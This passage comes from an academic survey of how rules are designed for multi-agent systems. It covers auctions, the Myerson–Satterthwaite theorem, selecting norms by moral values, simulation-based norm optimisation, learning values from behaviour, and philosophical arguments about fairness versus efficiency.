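In all these methods, the designer finishes the rules before the agents start. Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that this does not suit open societies, because it requires the possible states to be known in advance and to stay the same. The alternative is a program that writes norms as the system runs. It monitors the agents for conflicts, such as collisions between cars. It then uses earlier conflicts to identify a likely cause and adds a norm for that situation. Afterwards it tracks how well each norm performs and revises those that do badly. The program does not need access to the agents' code or help from the agents.

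Morales tested several versions of this program on simulated road traffic and on an online community, where users' complaints about inappropriate content took the place of collisions. Some versions merge specific norms into fewer general ones, so that agents have less to process. One is also designed to preserve as much of the agents' freedom as possible, much as a minimal law does. Another lets the designer set how much evidence the program needs before it adds a norm.

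A program that learns from conflicts cannot prevent the first one. This may be acceptable when the conflict is an offensive post, but not when it is a power cut to a home with medical equipment. Designers can prohibit the worst foreseeable states in advance and leave minor conflicts to the program. They can also let it learn in simulation first, although the quality of the norms will then depend on the quality of the simulation.

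### Second-price auctions

An outsider who watches for conflicts learns little about efficiency, because they cannot see how much each principal values a resource. Suppose a server pool has one spare hour, and three firms value it at 100, 70 and 40 points. The hour should go to the firm that values it most, but if the operator asks the firms how much they value it, each has a reason to exaggerate.

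In a *second-price auction*, each firm's agent submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, the first firm wins, pays 70 and gains 30. None of them can do better by misreporting:

- If the first firm bids 150, it still pays 70. If it bids 60, it loses the hour and the gain of 30.
- If the second firm bids 110, it wins but pays 100 for something it values at 70, and so loses 30.
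- The third firm would have to bid over 100 to win, and would then lose 60.

A firm's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does, so it does best to bid its true value whatever the others bid. If winners paid their own bids, the first firm would want to bid just over 70 and would have to guess the other bids. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanisms extend the idea to more complicated allocations by charging each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. In this example, the winner pays 70 because the hour would otherwise have gone to the second firm, which values it at 70.

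The argument depends on the bidders acting separately and the operator being honest. If the two highest bidders collude and the second-highest bids nothing, the price falls to 40. An operator who can see the bids may insert a false bid of 99 to raise the price. An auction therefore needs its own norms against collusion and false bids.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Trade becomes harder when the seller also has private information. Suppose a firm owns an hour of computing time that is worth 40 points to it, and another firm values that hour at 70. Trade would create 30 points of benefit. A VCG mechanism gets honest reports from both firms by basing each firm's price only on the other's report, so the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 70. The mechanism therefore pays out 30 points more than it collects, and someone else has to make up the difference.

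The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no rule can make trade between a buyer and a seller efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised all at once. The theorem applies when both act in their own interest, their private values are independent, and nobody can be sure in advance which of them values the good more.

Splitting the difference between a buyer's and a seller's prices can prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Buyers then gain by naming less than their true value, and sellers by naming more. In the standard equilibrium, a buyer with a value of 70 offers 55 and a seller with a value of 50 asks for about 58, so they miss a trade that would have created 20 points of benefit. They trade only when the buyer's value is at least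 25 points higher than the seller's, which captures about 84% of the possible benefit. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for values distributed this way, no voluntary and unsubsidised rule does better on average.

The split-the-difference rule loses some efficiency by missing trades, VCG requires a subsidy, and a rule that forces people to take part can make some of them worse off. Ghoroghi applies the theorem to insulation in rented homes, where the landlord pays for the work and the tenant gets the lower heating bills. In that case, public money can be part of the mechanism because it pays for agreements the two sides might not reach by themselves.

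The theorem does not cover, for example, a market where everyone knows that the seller's value is below 50 and the buyer's is above it. A fixed price of 50 then has all three properties. The losses tend to shrink as more buyers and sellers join a market. The theorem matters most for agents that bargain in pairs over something with no close substitute.

### Objections and replies

Critics of rules designed in advance object that the designer has to know too much. Designing social laws requires a list of states and actions, and the integer program also requires the value of each objective and the cost of each prohibition. One reply is that the designer needs to model only the shared system. For example, the program for the narrow door includes nothing about how the robots work or what they are carrying. When the shared system is too unpredictable to describe in advance, norms written at run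 time can fill some of the gaps.

Costs are a harder problem because principals may lie about them. In the door example, if the designer offers no compensation, A's agent can report a cost of 5 instead of 3, and the program will make B wait even though that costs more. If the designer repays whatever cost an agent reports, A's agent can report 3.9 and keep the extra 0.9.

Wu and colleagues address this by choosing the law through an auction. The agents report their costs, and the designer needs to know only how likely each possible cost is. Before comparing laws, the program replaces each reported cost with a higher *virtual cost* to account for the payment needed to keep agents honest. If every cost from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the virtual cost is twice the reported one. Using the earlier values, "A waits" now scores 16 − 6 = 10, "B waits" scores 16 − 8 = 8, and having no law still scores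 6. A therefore waits and receives 4 points. This is the highest cost it could have reported and still been chosen, so exaggerating would not increase the payment.

This auction maximises the designer's profit (the value of the law minus the payments), and the result may not be efficient. If waiting cost each robot 6 points, the virtual cost would be 12 and the auction would choose no law, even though making one robot wait would raise the total benefit from 6 to 10. The auction also relies on the designer's estimate of how likely each cost is. Ghoroghi notes that people may not agree on any such estimate for something like energy prices over 25 years, and a mechanism that rewards honesty under one forecast may not do so under another. Designers can judge rules by their worst result over a range of forecasts, or use VCG, which needs no forecast but may require a subsidy.

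Maximising total benefit also ignores who receives it. The optimal law at the door makes A wait every time, because this scores 13 rather than 12. The designer must think to correct this, either by compensating A, as the auction does, or by requiring the robots to take turns. Taking turns would score 12.5 on average, half a point less per meeting. In the second-price auction, "value" means willingness to pay, which depends on how much money a principal has as well as on need. Whether efficiency should come first is a moral question, which the calculation cannot settle.

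Finally, a safety proof covers only the situations in its model. The snake route prevents collisions as long as every robot keeps moving. If one breaks down, the robot behind cannot sense it and will run into it. The norm against entering occupied points works in Alves and colleagues' model because only one agent moves at a time. If two could move at once, both might enter the same empty point without violating the norm. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz mention that an agent with a failed sensor may break the law because it misjudges its state.

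Once designers know about such a case, they can add it to the model and derive a new law, for instance one that keeps the robots further apart and gives them sensors. They will still miss some cases, just as people drafting a contract cannot foresee every dispute. For a building's control system, Ghoroghi recommends a tested default that takes over when the system refuses a command, and continued monitoring after it permits one. A well-designed law is still needed alongside these runtime checks, because it prevents the foreseeable failures and leaves fewer for the monitors to catch.

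## Designing rules from moral values

The law that makes robot A wait at the door every time is optimal only because the calculation leaves out fairness. A designer can add a term for fairness, but must first decide what fairness means at a door and how fair each possible rule is. Several research groups have developed methods for choosing rules based on moral values, either alone or together with other criteria. Whether values should outrank efficiency and safety is a separate dispute. The methods differ mainly in whether they link rules to values through the designer's judgement, a simulation, the agents' own reasoning or records of behaviour.

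### Selecting norms by the values they support

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) extends the airport method of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in which software chooses the best compatible set of candidate norms within a budget. The paper adds a rating from −1 to 1 for how each norm affects each value. A rating of 1 means the norm fully promotes the value, 0 means it has no effect, and −1 means it fully demotes the value.

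The method again turns a ranking of values into numbers, but each value is now worth a small amount of its own plus the worth of the values directly below it. To score a norm, the method multiplies the norm's rating for each value by that value's worth and adds the results. The score of a set of norms is the sum of their scores.

Suppose, in an invented case, that the homes sharing an energy reserve care about fairness and privacy and rank fairness higher. If each value's own amount is 1, privacy is worth 1 and fairness is worth 1 + 1 = 2. There are three candidate norms:

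- *Publication*: every agent must publish how much its user drew each night.
- *Secrecy*: no agent may reveal how much its user drew.
- *Equal cap*: no user may draw more than an equal share.

| Norm | Fairness rating | Privacy rating | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1 | −0.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Secrecy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal cap | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The variables *p*, *s* and *c* are 1 if the society adopts publication, secrecy and the cap, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises 1.5*p* + *s* + *c*. Because publication and secrecy conflict, *p* + *s* ≤ 1, and the budget *b* requires 3*p* + *s* + 2*c* ≤ *b*. With a budget of 5, the best set is publication with the cap, which scores 2.5. With a budget of 4, that set exceeds the budget, and the best set is secrecy with the cap, which scores 2.

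In the published formula, each value's own amount is a random number between 0 and 1, which makes ties very unlikely but can also change the result when nobody's ranking has changed. If all numbers in that range are equally likely and the budget is unlimited, secrecy would replace publication in a quarter of runs. That share would rise to half if the designer rated publication's effect on privacy at −1 instead of −0.5. A careful user would repeat the calculation many times and report how often each set wins.

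Negative ratings need similar care. In the airport example, free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, while every passport or form rule does the reverse. Serramia and colleagues report that the best choice for a society that prefers free movement is free crossing plus a form for one group of passengers. With the ratings they list, free crossing alone scores higher, because the form demotes the preferred value. Their answer is correct only if the solver ignores demotion. The formula also divides by the sum of all the candidates' scores, which is negative here, so the solver would select the worst set.

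Computing time is a smaller problem. Choosing the best set of norms is NP-hard, but with 5,000 candidates the solver typically took under four minutes on an ordinary PC, and including values made little difference to the time. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method for public consultations such as those on the French website Parlement et Citoyens, where citizens had made 1,411 proposals by November 2017. Collecting the ratings would be harder than computing the best set. With 5,000 norms and only ten values, somebody would have to supply 50,000 ratings. The speed tests avoided this work by setting every rating to 1.

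### Lessons from norm selection

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, members of the same group, later described two weaknesses of this method in *Value-aligned AI*. The ratings are hard to determine and can bias the selection. Scores also add up, as in the earlier airport method, so several "mediocre" norms can together outscore one that promotes the most preferred values.

Serramia and colleagues now favour a method without scores. The designer only labels which values each norm promotes, and the software ranks the norms by those values. It then compares sets of norms by strict priority, starting with the most preferred norms. In the example of the reserve, publication and the cap both promote fairness, while secrecy promotes only privacy, so the method selects publication with the cap, no matter how many privacy norms are on the other side. If the labels record only whether a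 norm promotes a value, strict priority ignores how much it does so, and a norm that makes the reserve slightly fairer beats one that protects privacy a great deal. Serramia and colleagues note that designers can use finer labels, including labels for norms that demote a value, but each refinement adds back some of the work that the method was meant to avoid.

Both versions depend on the designer to link norms to values correctly. Mistakes are easy to make. *Value-aligned AI* reverses the links in its airport example, where the passport rule supports free movement and permission to cross supports safety. Software with these labels would choose the wrong norm and give no warning. Serramia and colleagues reply that the designer acts as a policymaker and knows the field well enough to judge what each norm promotes. This is plausible for a passport check, whose effect is easy to foresee, but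 less so for a tax rate, whose effect on equality depends on how thousands of payments interact.

### Setting the parameters of norms

Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra object that the ratings are used in the calculation without justification. They take a *consequentialist* view, judging norms by their results. In their method, the designer defines a measure for each value, simulates the society under many versions of the rules and keeps the version that scores best.

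An earlier definition, from Sierra and other colleagues in 2019, treated *alignment* as the average change in a value measure over the steps of the society's possible paths. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, score only the last state of each path, on the grounds that norms are worth as much as the outcomes they produce. In the version that Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, set out in full, the alignment of a set of norms *N* with a value *v* is

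alignment(*N*, *v*) = the average of *f*ᵥ(final state) over the paths possible under *N*

The function *f*ᵥ scores each state from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it).

The example is a society of 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the software ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Each group pays a share of its wealth into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is then divided among the groups. Ten agents always try to evade the tax, and they pay the tax plus a fine if caught. Four norms set the tax rates, the share of the fund that each group receives, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the fine. The norms contain 12 numbers in total, which the designer chooses.

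The two values are equality and fairness:

- *Equality* is 1 − 2*G*, where *G* is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything.
- *Fairness* is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group.

Montes and Sierra searched for the best numbers with a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidate rule systems and repeatedly combines the best of them. They scored each candidate on 500 simulated paths of ten rounds.

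| Rules optimised for | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | Chance of catching an evader (%) | Fine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 |

The equality rules score 0.95. They take a fairly similar share of everyone's wealth and return fairly similar amounts, which reduces the Gini index from about 0.33 to about 0.03.

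The fairness rules score 0.93, meaning about 96% of evaders finish in the poorest group. An evader caught in either of the two richest groups loses everything, and over ten rounds almost every evader is caught at least once. The poorest group receives only 2% of the fund, so it is hard to leave. But this group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck there too. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the rules impoverish many law-abiding agents. The fairness score does not reflect this because it depends only on where the evaders finish.

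When a designer reduces a value to one number, as in this example, the search will use any means that the number does not penalize, including means that most people would call unfair. Montes and Sierra deliberately leave the meaning of each value to the designer, who is expected to inspect the results, correct the measure and search again. Here, the designer could subtract points from the measure for honest agents in poverty, but this kind of correction depends on someone noticing the defect.

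Scoring only the final state also ignores how agents fare along the way. A policy that leaves half the society destitute for nine rounds and compensates them in the tenth gets a perfect score for equality. The older definition has the same problem if it measures the change at each step as the new score minus the old one, because the intermediate scores cancel and only the first and last states matter. Montes and Sierra mention a better remedy, which is to score every state along the path and use the average or the minimum. Values that concern how people are treated, such as a right to be heard before a fine, require additional data. The designer has to make the simulation record whether each agent had a hearing, because wealth alone doesn't show this.

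The simulated society is also very simple. Evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, even when the tax takes 72% of their wealth in a single round. Real principals would hide their wealth or leave. Montes and Sierra say that the model is not meant to represent real tax policy, and they expect the best norms to change once agents can decide whether to comply. The tax rates in the table are therefore useful for understanding the method but not for setting taxes. The method can handle agents that make this choice, since it only requires a simulation.

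### Crediting individual norms

A search of this kind produces 12 numbers but doesn't show which of them matter. Montes and Sierra measure each norm's contribution with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing the result of teamwork among the members of a team. The designer calculates it by adding the norms one at a time, recording how much each one raises the alignment, and averaging over all possible orders.

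Suppose a society has only two norms, detection and fines, and its alignment is 0 with neither, 0.2 with detection alone, 0 with fines alone and 0.8 with both. Detection adds 0.2 if it is introduced first and 0.8 if it is introduced second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Fines add 0 if introduced first and 0.6 if introduced second, so their Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to the total gain of 0.8.

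| Norm | Shapley value for equality | Shapley value for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The fairness column confirms that the rules work partly by affecting everyone's income. How the fund is shared out matters about as much as catching evaders.

In the equality column, the value of 0.03 for the norm on sharing out the fund shows only that the optimised shares are little better than equal ones. To remove this norm, Montes and Sierra replace its numbers with equal shares of 20% for each group, which is already a strongly equalising policy. They conclude that collecting the tax accounts for nearly all the improvement in equality, but a tax that takes the same share from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the best rates are not far from equal. Anyone who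 uses Shapley values to decide which norms to drop needs to know what would replace them.

A Shapley value of zero can also be misleading. When Montes and Sierra optimised for both moral values together, the tax norm had a Shapley value of zero, although it took up to 79% of a group's wealth. In that rule system, a norm can raise alignment in some combinations and lower it in others, so its average contribution can be zero.

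### Testing whether two values are compatible

Two values are *compatible to degree d* under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least *d*. Montes and Sierra tested this by taking the norms that are best for one value and measuring their alignment with the other. They also searched for two compromises. One maximises the product of the two alignments, adjusted so that two negative alignments do not count as a success. The other maximises the lower alignment.

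| Rules | Equality | Fairness | Compatible to degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes or fines | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Best product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Best lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The rules for fairness also make the society more equal, but the rules for equality do less to promote fairness. They leave most evaders outside the poorest group, and in the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest agents. A designer who tested only the fairness rules would conclude that the two values are compatible, but their compatibility depends on which rules are used.

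The last row has the highest degree of compatibility, but its agents form two clusters, one with less than 50 units of wealth and one with more. All the evaders are in the poorer cluster. The Gini index is still low because the clusters are narrow and not very far apart. Some people who care about equality would object to a society with two classes, even if its Gini index is low.

### Optimising for several values at once

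Both compromises build a decision about priorities into the formula. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, postpone that decision. Their software searches for the *trade-off front* (or Pareto front), the set of rule systems for which no alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another. In the table above, the society without taxes or fines drops out because several others beat it on both values. The other four stay because none of them beats another on both.

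Riad and colleagues reused the tax society. With equality and fairness as the only values, they found rules with almost perfect equality and the highest fairness score in the search, so the two values hardly conflicted. These results cannot be compared with the compromises of Montes and Sierra, which look much worse, because the reported fairness scores go up to 7, whereas the formula given for fairness cannot exceed 1.

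They then added three aims for particular groups: a larger share of total wealth for the richest group, larger gains for the second richest, and a low tax rate for the poorest. The conflicts were now severe. The richest fifth held 20% of the wealth under the rules that were best for equality, but 99.9% under the rules that were best for that fifth. Under the latter rules, the poorest group paid about 98% of its wealth in tax every round.

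Both rule systems are on the front, because neither can do better on its strongest value without doing worse on another. The front excludes only rule systems that could improve on one value with no loss on the others, so it still includes some that almost everyone would reject. A group's wish for more money is also handled in the same way as a moral value, so if a designer enters interests as values, the front will include rules that serve those interests and little else. Riad and colleagues leave the final choice to a decision-maker and suggest adding software that recommends one solution. That software would need an order of priority, or limits and floors like those for the server pool.

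The front also depends on the search algorithm. Riad and colleagues compared four algorithms, and one performed very badly with two values but, with five values, was among the best on one of the two quality measures. A good compromise may therefore be missing from a front only because the algorithm failed to find it.

### Breaking a norm for the sake of its values

However well a designer chooses the norms, situations will arise that the model does not cover. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, use a well-known example from legal philosophy. A city puts up bollards to protect people in a park from vehicles. When someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards keep the ambulance out, so the rule endangers a person it was meant to protect. A meter that stops at 2.29 kWh has the same defect when a home needs more power for medical equipment. Replacing the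 bollards with a fine helps only if the driver can recognize that the emergency justifies breaking the rule.

Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to reason about the values behind a norm. The agent has a model of what each action would lead to, and each step in the model is labelled with the values it promotes or demotes. The agent uses these labels to construct arguments for and against each action. An objection defeats an argument only if the agent ranks the objection's value at least as high as the argument's.

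Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with road traffic. In an invented example of the same kind, a broken-down lorry blocks a self-driving car's lane, and the car may not legally cross the solid line into the other lane. The car ranks safety first, obeying the law second and punctuality third. It can wait, cross the line when the road is clear, or drive along the pavement.

- On an ordinary trip, the argument for crossing is punctuality. The objection that crossing is illegal ranks higher, so the car waits.
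- If a passenger urgently needs a hospital, the argument for crossing is safety. The legal objection now ranks lower and fails, so the car may cross.
- Driving along the pavement would also help the passenger, but it endangers pedestrians. That objection rests on safety too, so it ranks equally high and succeeds.

The car can use the same ranking of values to decide whether to break the rule and which way of breaking it is acceptable. A list of exceptions would work only for cases someone had anticipated.

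This method risks letting an agent justify almost anything. A car that ranks punctuality above the law would cross the line on every trip. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that the method requires an acceptable set of values in an acceptable order. Even then, it may not settle what the agent should do. In another of their examples, an ant has promised to pay a grasshopper for a summer of singing, but the harvest fails and there is not enough food for both. The ant can justify keeping its promise or breaking it, depending on how it ranks justice and its own life.

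Montes and Sierra raise a further difficulty for all methods of this type: in an open society, the designer can't install an order of values in other people's agents or check which one they use. The institution can instead require an agent that breaks a norm to submit its argument for doing so, and judge that argument by an order of values published in advance. Good arguments could then become written exceptions. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe a similar process among people, citing the philosopher R. M. Hare, who regarded moral rules as stored conclusions from earlier hard thinking. For example, United States courts developed an exception for cars to the constitutional limits on searches.

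### Learning values from behaviour

All these methods need someone to state what the values mean and how they rank. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both from data in two steps. First, experts compare pairs of action sequences and say how much better one serves a given value, and a neural network learns a measure of that value from their answers. Second, an algorithm observes an agent and looks for the weights on the values that would best explain its behaviour. This step is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers goals from behaviour.

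Their running example is a choice between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, although it scores worse on efficiency, which carries more weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units. If the designer measured travel time in minutes instead of hours, the same driver would need a much smaller weight on efficiency.

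The method was tested in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible whatever the danger. The learned measures ranked more than 98% of random pairs of action sequences correctly, and the algorithm recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. Recovering the weights was easier than it would be outside a simulation, because the algorithm could use the firefighters' complete decision rules instead of a limited sample of their actions.

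The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The algorithm learned to choose the same routes as the simulated drivers, but it sometimes misjudged how much weight they gave each value. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time chooses much the same routes as one who also cares about the environment. The estimated weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes.

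This error hardly matters for predicting traffic on the same roads, but it can matter a great deal for designing rules, because new rules change the conditions that produced the data. Suppose the city considers a lower speed limit that saves fuel but makes trips longer. If it relied on the estimated weights, it would count the saved fuel as a benefit to this driver, who gives fuel no weight, and would underestimate how much the driver minds the delay.

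The method also assumes that agents act on their values and consider other motives only to break ties. Someone who takes the slow, cheap route because they are short of money would therefore appear to care about saving fuel. The method further assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say this may not hold in multicultural societies. In 2025 they applied a related method to real preference data, but only for single decisions, and they have not yet tested sequences of decisions on real data.

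They propose *active learning*, in which the software chooses what to ask people next instead of learning from a fixed set of records. On the Shanghai roads, it could ask drivers to choose between a fast route that uses a lot of fuel and a slow one that uses little. Their answers would separate how much they value speed from how much they value saving fuel, which ordinary driving does not.

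## Arguments over which criterion should come first

A designer who knows how much drivers care about speed and fuel must still decide how far those values should govern the traffic rules. A designer could treat fairness as a condition that every rule must meet, weigh it against other benefits, or leave it to governments. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have argued over these choices for decades, mostly about laws for people. Their arguments concern benefits and wrongs to people, so in an agent society they apply to principals and to anyone else the agents affect. Some of the arguments also assume features of human societies that a marketplace for agents may lack, such as a state that collects taxes.

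### Justice as the first virtue of institutions

The best-known case for putting moral values first comes from a philosopher. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, compares justice in institutions with truth in theories. People give up a false theory however elegant it is, and he thinks they should likewise reform or abolish unjust laws however efficient they are. The argument has three steps:

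1. Each person has a standing that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override.
2. A law that takes freedom from some people so that others gain more violates that standing.
3. Society must therefore change the law, even if the total gain is large.

Mandle (2012) explains in *Part I of A Theory of Justice* that institutions can have other virtues but may not achieve them by sacrificing justice. The only exception is an injustice that prevents a greater one.

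Rawls concedes that these opening claims are probably too strong, and he spends the rest of the book looking for a defensible version. He imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own position in it. He argues that they would not gamble with their basic liberties, so they would secure those equally for everyone first. They would then allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged (the *difference principle*) and come with positions that are open to everyone. The final wording, which Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2015) reproduces, puts the principles in strict order, with liberty first.

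This argument applies to some agent societies better than to others. Rawls wrote about a country's constitution and main economic arrangements, which shape people's prospects from birth, and warned that his principles may not suit private associations. A firm that dislikes the rules of a server pool can often rent servers elsewhere, but a household cannot easily leave its local power grid. The case for putting justice first is therefore stronger for agents that distribute power or screen job applicants than for agents that trade advertising space. The first step of the argument is also about people, but many principals are companies. A small company may deserve protection because of the people who depend on it, but it does not have a person's claim to liberty.

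Rawls also assumes that nearly everyone obeys just rules, but the designer of an open society cannot assume this. A marketplace might, for example, stop cheats from returning under new names by refusing all new accounts, which would be unfair to honest newcomers. A theory that assumes obedience gives little guidance on how much of this unfairness to accept.

### Efficiency and safety as moral aims

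Another argument for putting values first is that nobody can avoid them. Ranking efficiency first means accepting that a large gain for one principal can make up for a loss to another. Ranking safety first also involves a moral judgement, as the risk limit for the server pool showed. A designer who presents either ranking as technical has made that judgement without giving anyone a chance to object. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) similarly starts from the premise that design is never free of values, and wants designers to ask the people affected for their priorities and write them down. The premise holds even when the agents make no moral decisions, as on a smart highway where the road controls the cars and the designer has settled the moral dilemmas in advance.

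Even the measurement of efficiency involves such judgements. Suppose a server pool must close for maintenance in the morning, the afternoon or the night, and the operator wants the time that suits its two firms best overall. Each firm can say how much it prefers one time to another, but the operator needs a common scale to add up the answers. Rawls discusses two candidates. One gives each participant's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The other also gives the worst option 0, but makes each participant's scores add up to 1. With invented preferences, the two scales lead to different choices:

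| | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, best option = 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Firm B, best option = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | 1 | **1.1** | 0.9 |
| Firm A, scores add up to 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Firm B, scores add up to 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| **Total** | **0.91** | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Although both scales seem to treat the firms equally, the second gives less weight to firm B's strongest preference because B has two options it likes. The first, as Rawls points out, oddly gives stronger claims to people with simple desires, because a small amount of a resource takes them most of the way from 0 to 1. An agent could exploit this by understating how much its principal wants.

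These arguments support openness about values more than any particular order of criteria. If efficiency is a moral aim, a designer who ranks it first is putting a moral value first, so "values first" no longer rules anything out. The real disagreement is whether values such as fairness, liberty and privacy should limit the pursuit of total benefit.

Some computer scientists give a more specific reason for considering these values when writing the rules. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2020) object that research on AI ethics has concentrated on single machines, such as a car that must choose whom to hit, although ethical problems arise between the people and organisations that agents serve. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) use the term *macro ethics* for the ethics of governing the whole system. Suppose that ten landlords' agents each turn down the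 riskiest tenth of applicants. Each policy may be defensible, but if all ten agents use the same model, they will all turn down the same people, so somebody has to check fairness at the level of the rules.

Moral values can be included among the criteria without coming first, because they can be weighed against the others. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, simulated a pandemic in which agents decided whether to wear masks and could justify breaking the norm. Agents that considered their own and others' values resolved more conflicts and revealed less private information. These agents weigh values differently depending on the situation. In one illustration, an agent gives health 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic and the reverse in normal times, which a fixed order of priority would not allow.

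### A proof that fairness can hurt everyone

Two law professors defend efficiency in a broad sense that covers everything people care about, including a taste for fairness if they have one. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend a proof they had published in 2001. The *Pareto principle* holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, it is the better option. A method of choosing rules is *welfarist* if it depends only on how well off each person is, by that person's own preferences. Their argument is short:

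1. A designer should not choose a rule if everyone prefers another available rule.
2. Any method that gives independent weight to something besides welfare will do so in some situations.
3. Designers should therefore use a method that depends only on welfare.

A hypothetical example shows why the second step is true. Suppose a marketplace with two firms can penalise a firm with or without a hearing first. Each firm gains 10 points under either rule, counting everything that matters to it, including wrongful penalties and any resentment at being punished without a hearing. A designer who believes hearings are right in themselves adds 1 point for them, so the rule with hearings scores 21 and the other scores 20.

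Suppose the rule without hearings also gives each firm an extra 0.1 points. That rule scores 20.2, and the designer still chooses hearings, although both firms prefer the rule without them. Giving hearings a smaller weight does not remove the conflict, because a smaller gain for the firms would produce it again. The general proof needs one assumption, *continuity*, which means that a tiny increase in some good for everyone changes the score only by a tiny amount.

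The proof does not affect fairness values that concern how gains are distributed. If everyone gains more under another rule, the worst-off firm does too, so a guaranteed minimum gain can never exclude a rule that everyone prefers to an accepted one. The conflict with the Pareto principle arises from values that concern how people are treated, such as hearings, privacy or deserved punishment. Even there, a designer can use fairness to break exact ties in welfare. The proof does not cover this method because it is not continuous, and the method never favours a rule that everyone finds worse. Giving hearings strict priority is not continuous either, but it openly violates the Pareto principle, since the designer would insist on hearings however much the firms would gain without them.

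Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang replied in 2003 that the proof applies within a single society and does not stop different societies from using different welfare formulas for moral reasons. Kaplow and Shavell agree, but answer that the notions of fairness they criticise concern decisions inside one society. Under the 2003 argument, a company that runs several marketplaces could give the worst-off buyer a heavy weight in a market for medicines and a light one in a market for advertising, while still basing each market's rules only on the welfare of the people involved.

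The remaining dispute is about which criterion to apply first. Rawls's principles refer to liberties and other goods, not to welfare, so anyone who accepts them must sometimes accept a rule that everyone likes less than an alternative. A defender could say that rights matter more than these preferences, or that people can get used to mistreatment and stop objecting.

The Pareto principle is also harder to apply in practice in an agent society, because unanimity among agents is weaker evidence of what people want than unanimity among people. Pricing agents that collude may all prefer the arrangement while their customers pay higher prices, so "everyone" has to include people who have no agent in the system. An agent may also misreport what its principal wants. The principle therefore gives a designer no reason to approve a rule merely because every agent has accepted it.

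### Wealth as a substitute for welfare

Designers can rarely observe welfare, so they usually measure efficiency by what principals are willing to pay. *Is Wealth a Value?* (Dworkin, 1980) attacks a theory then influential among American lawyers, that courts should maximise wealth measured in this way. In Dworkin's example, a poor, sick man owns a book that is one of his few comforts, and would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. A rich man would pay $3 for it on the off chance that he will read it. If an official takes the book without compensation and gives it to the rich man, society's wealth rises by $1. Dworkin denies that this makes society better in any respect.

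One defence of wealth maximisation is that wealthier societies tend to have more of other good things. But then those other things are the real aim, and defenders must show that pursuing wealth reliably produces them.

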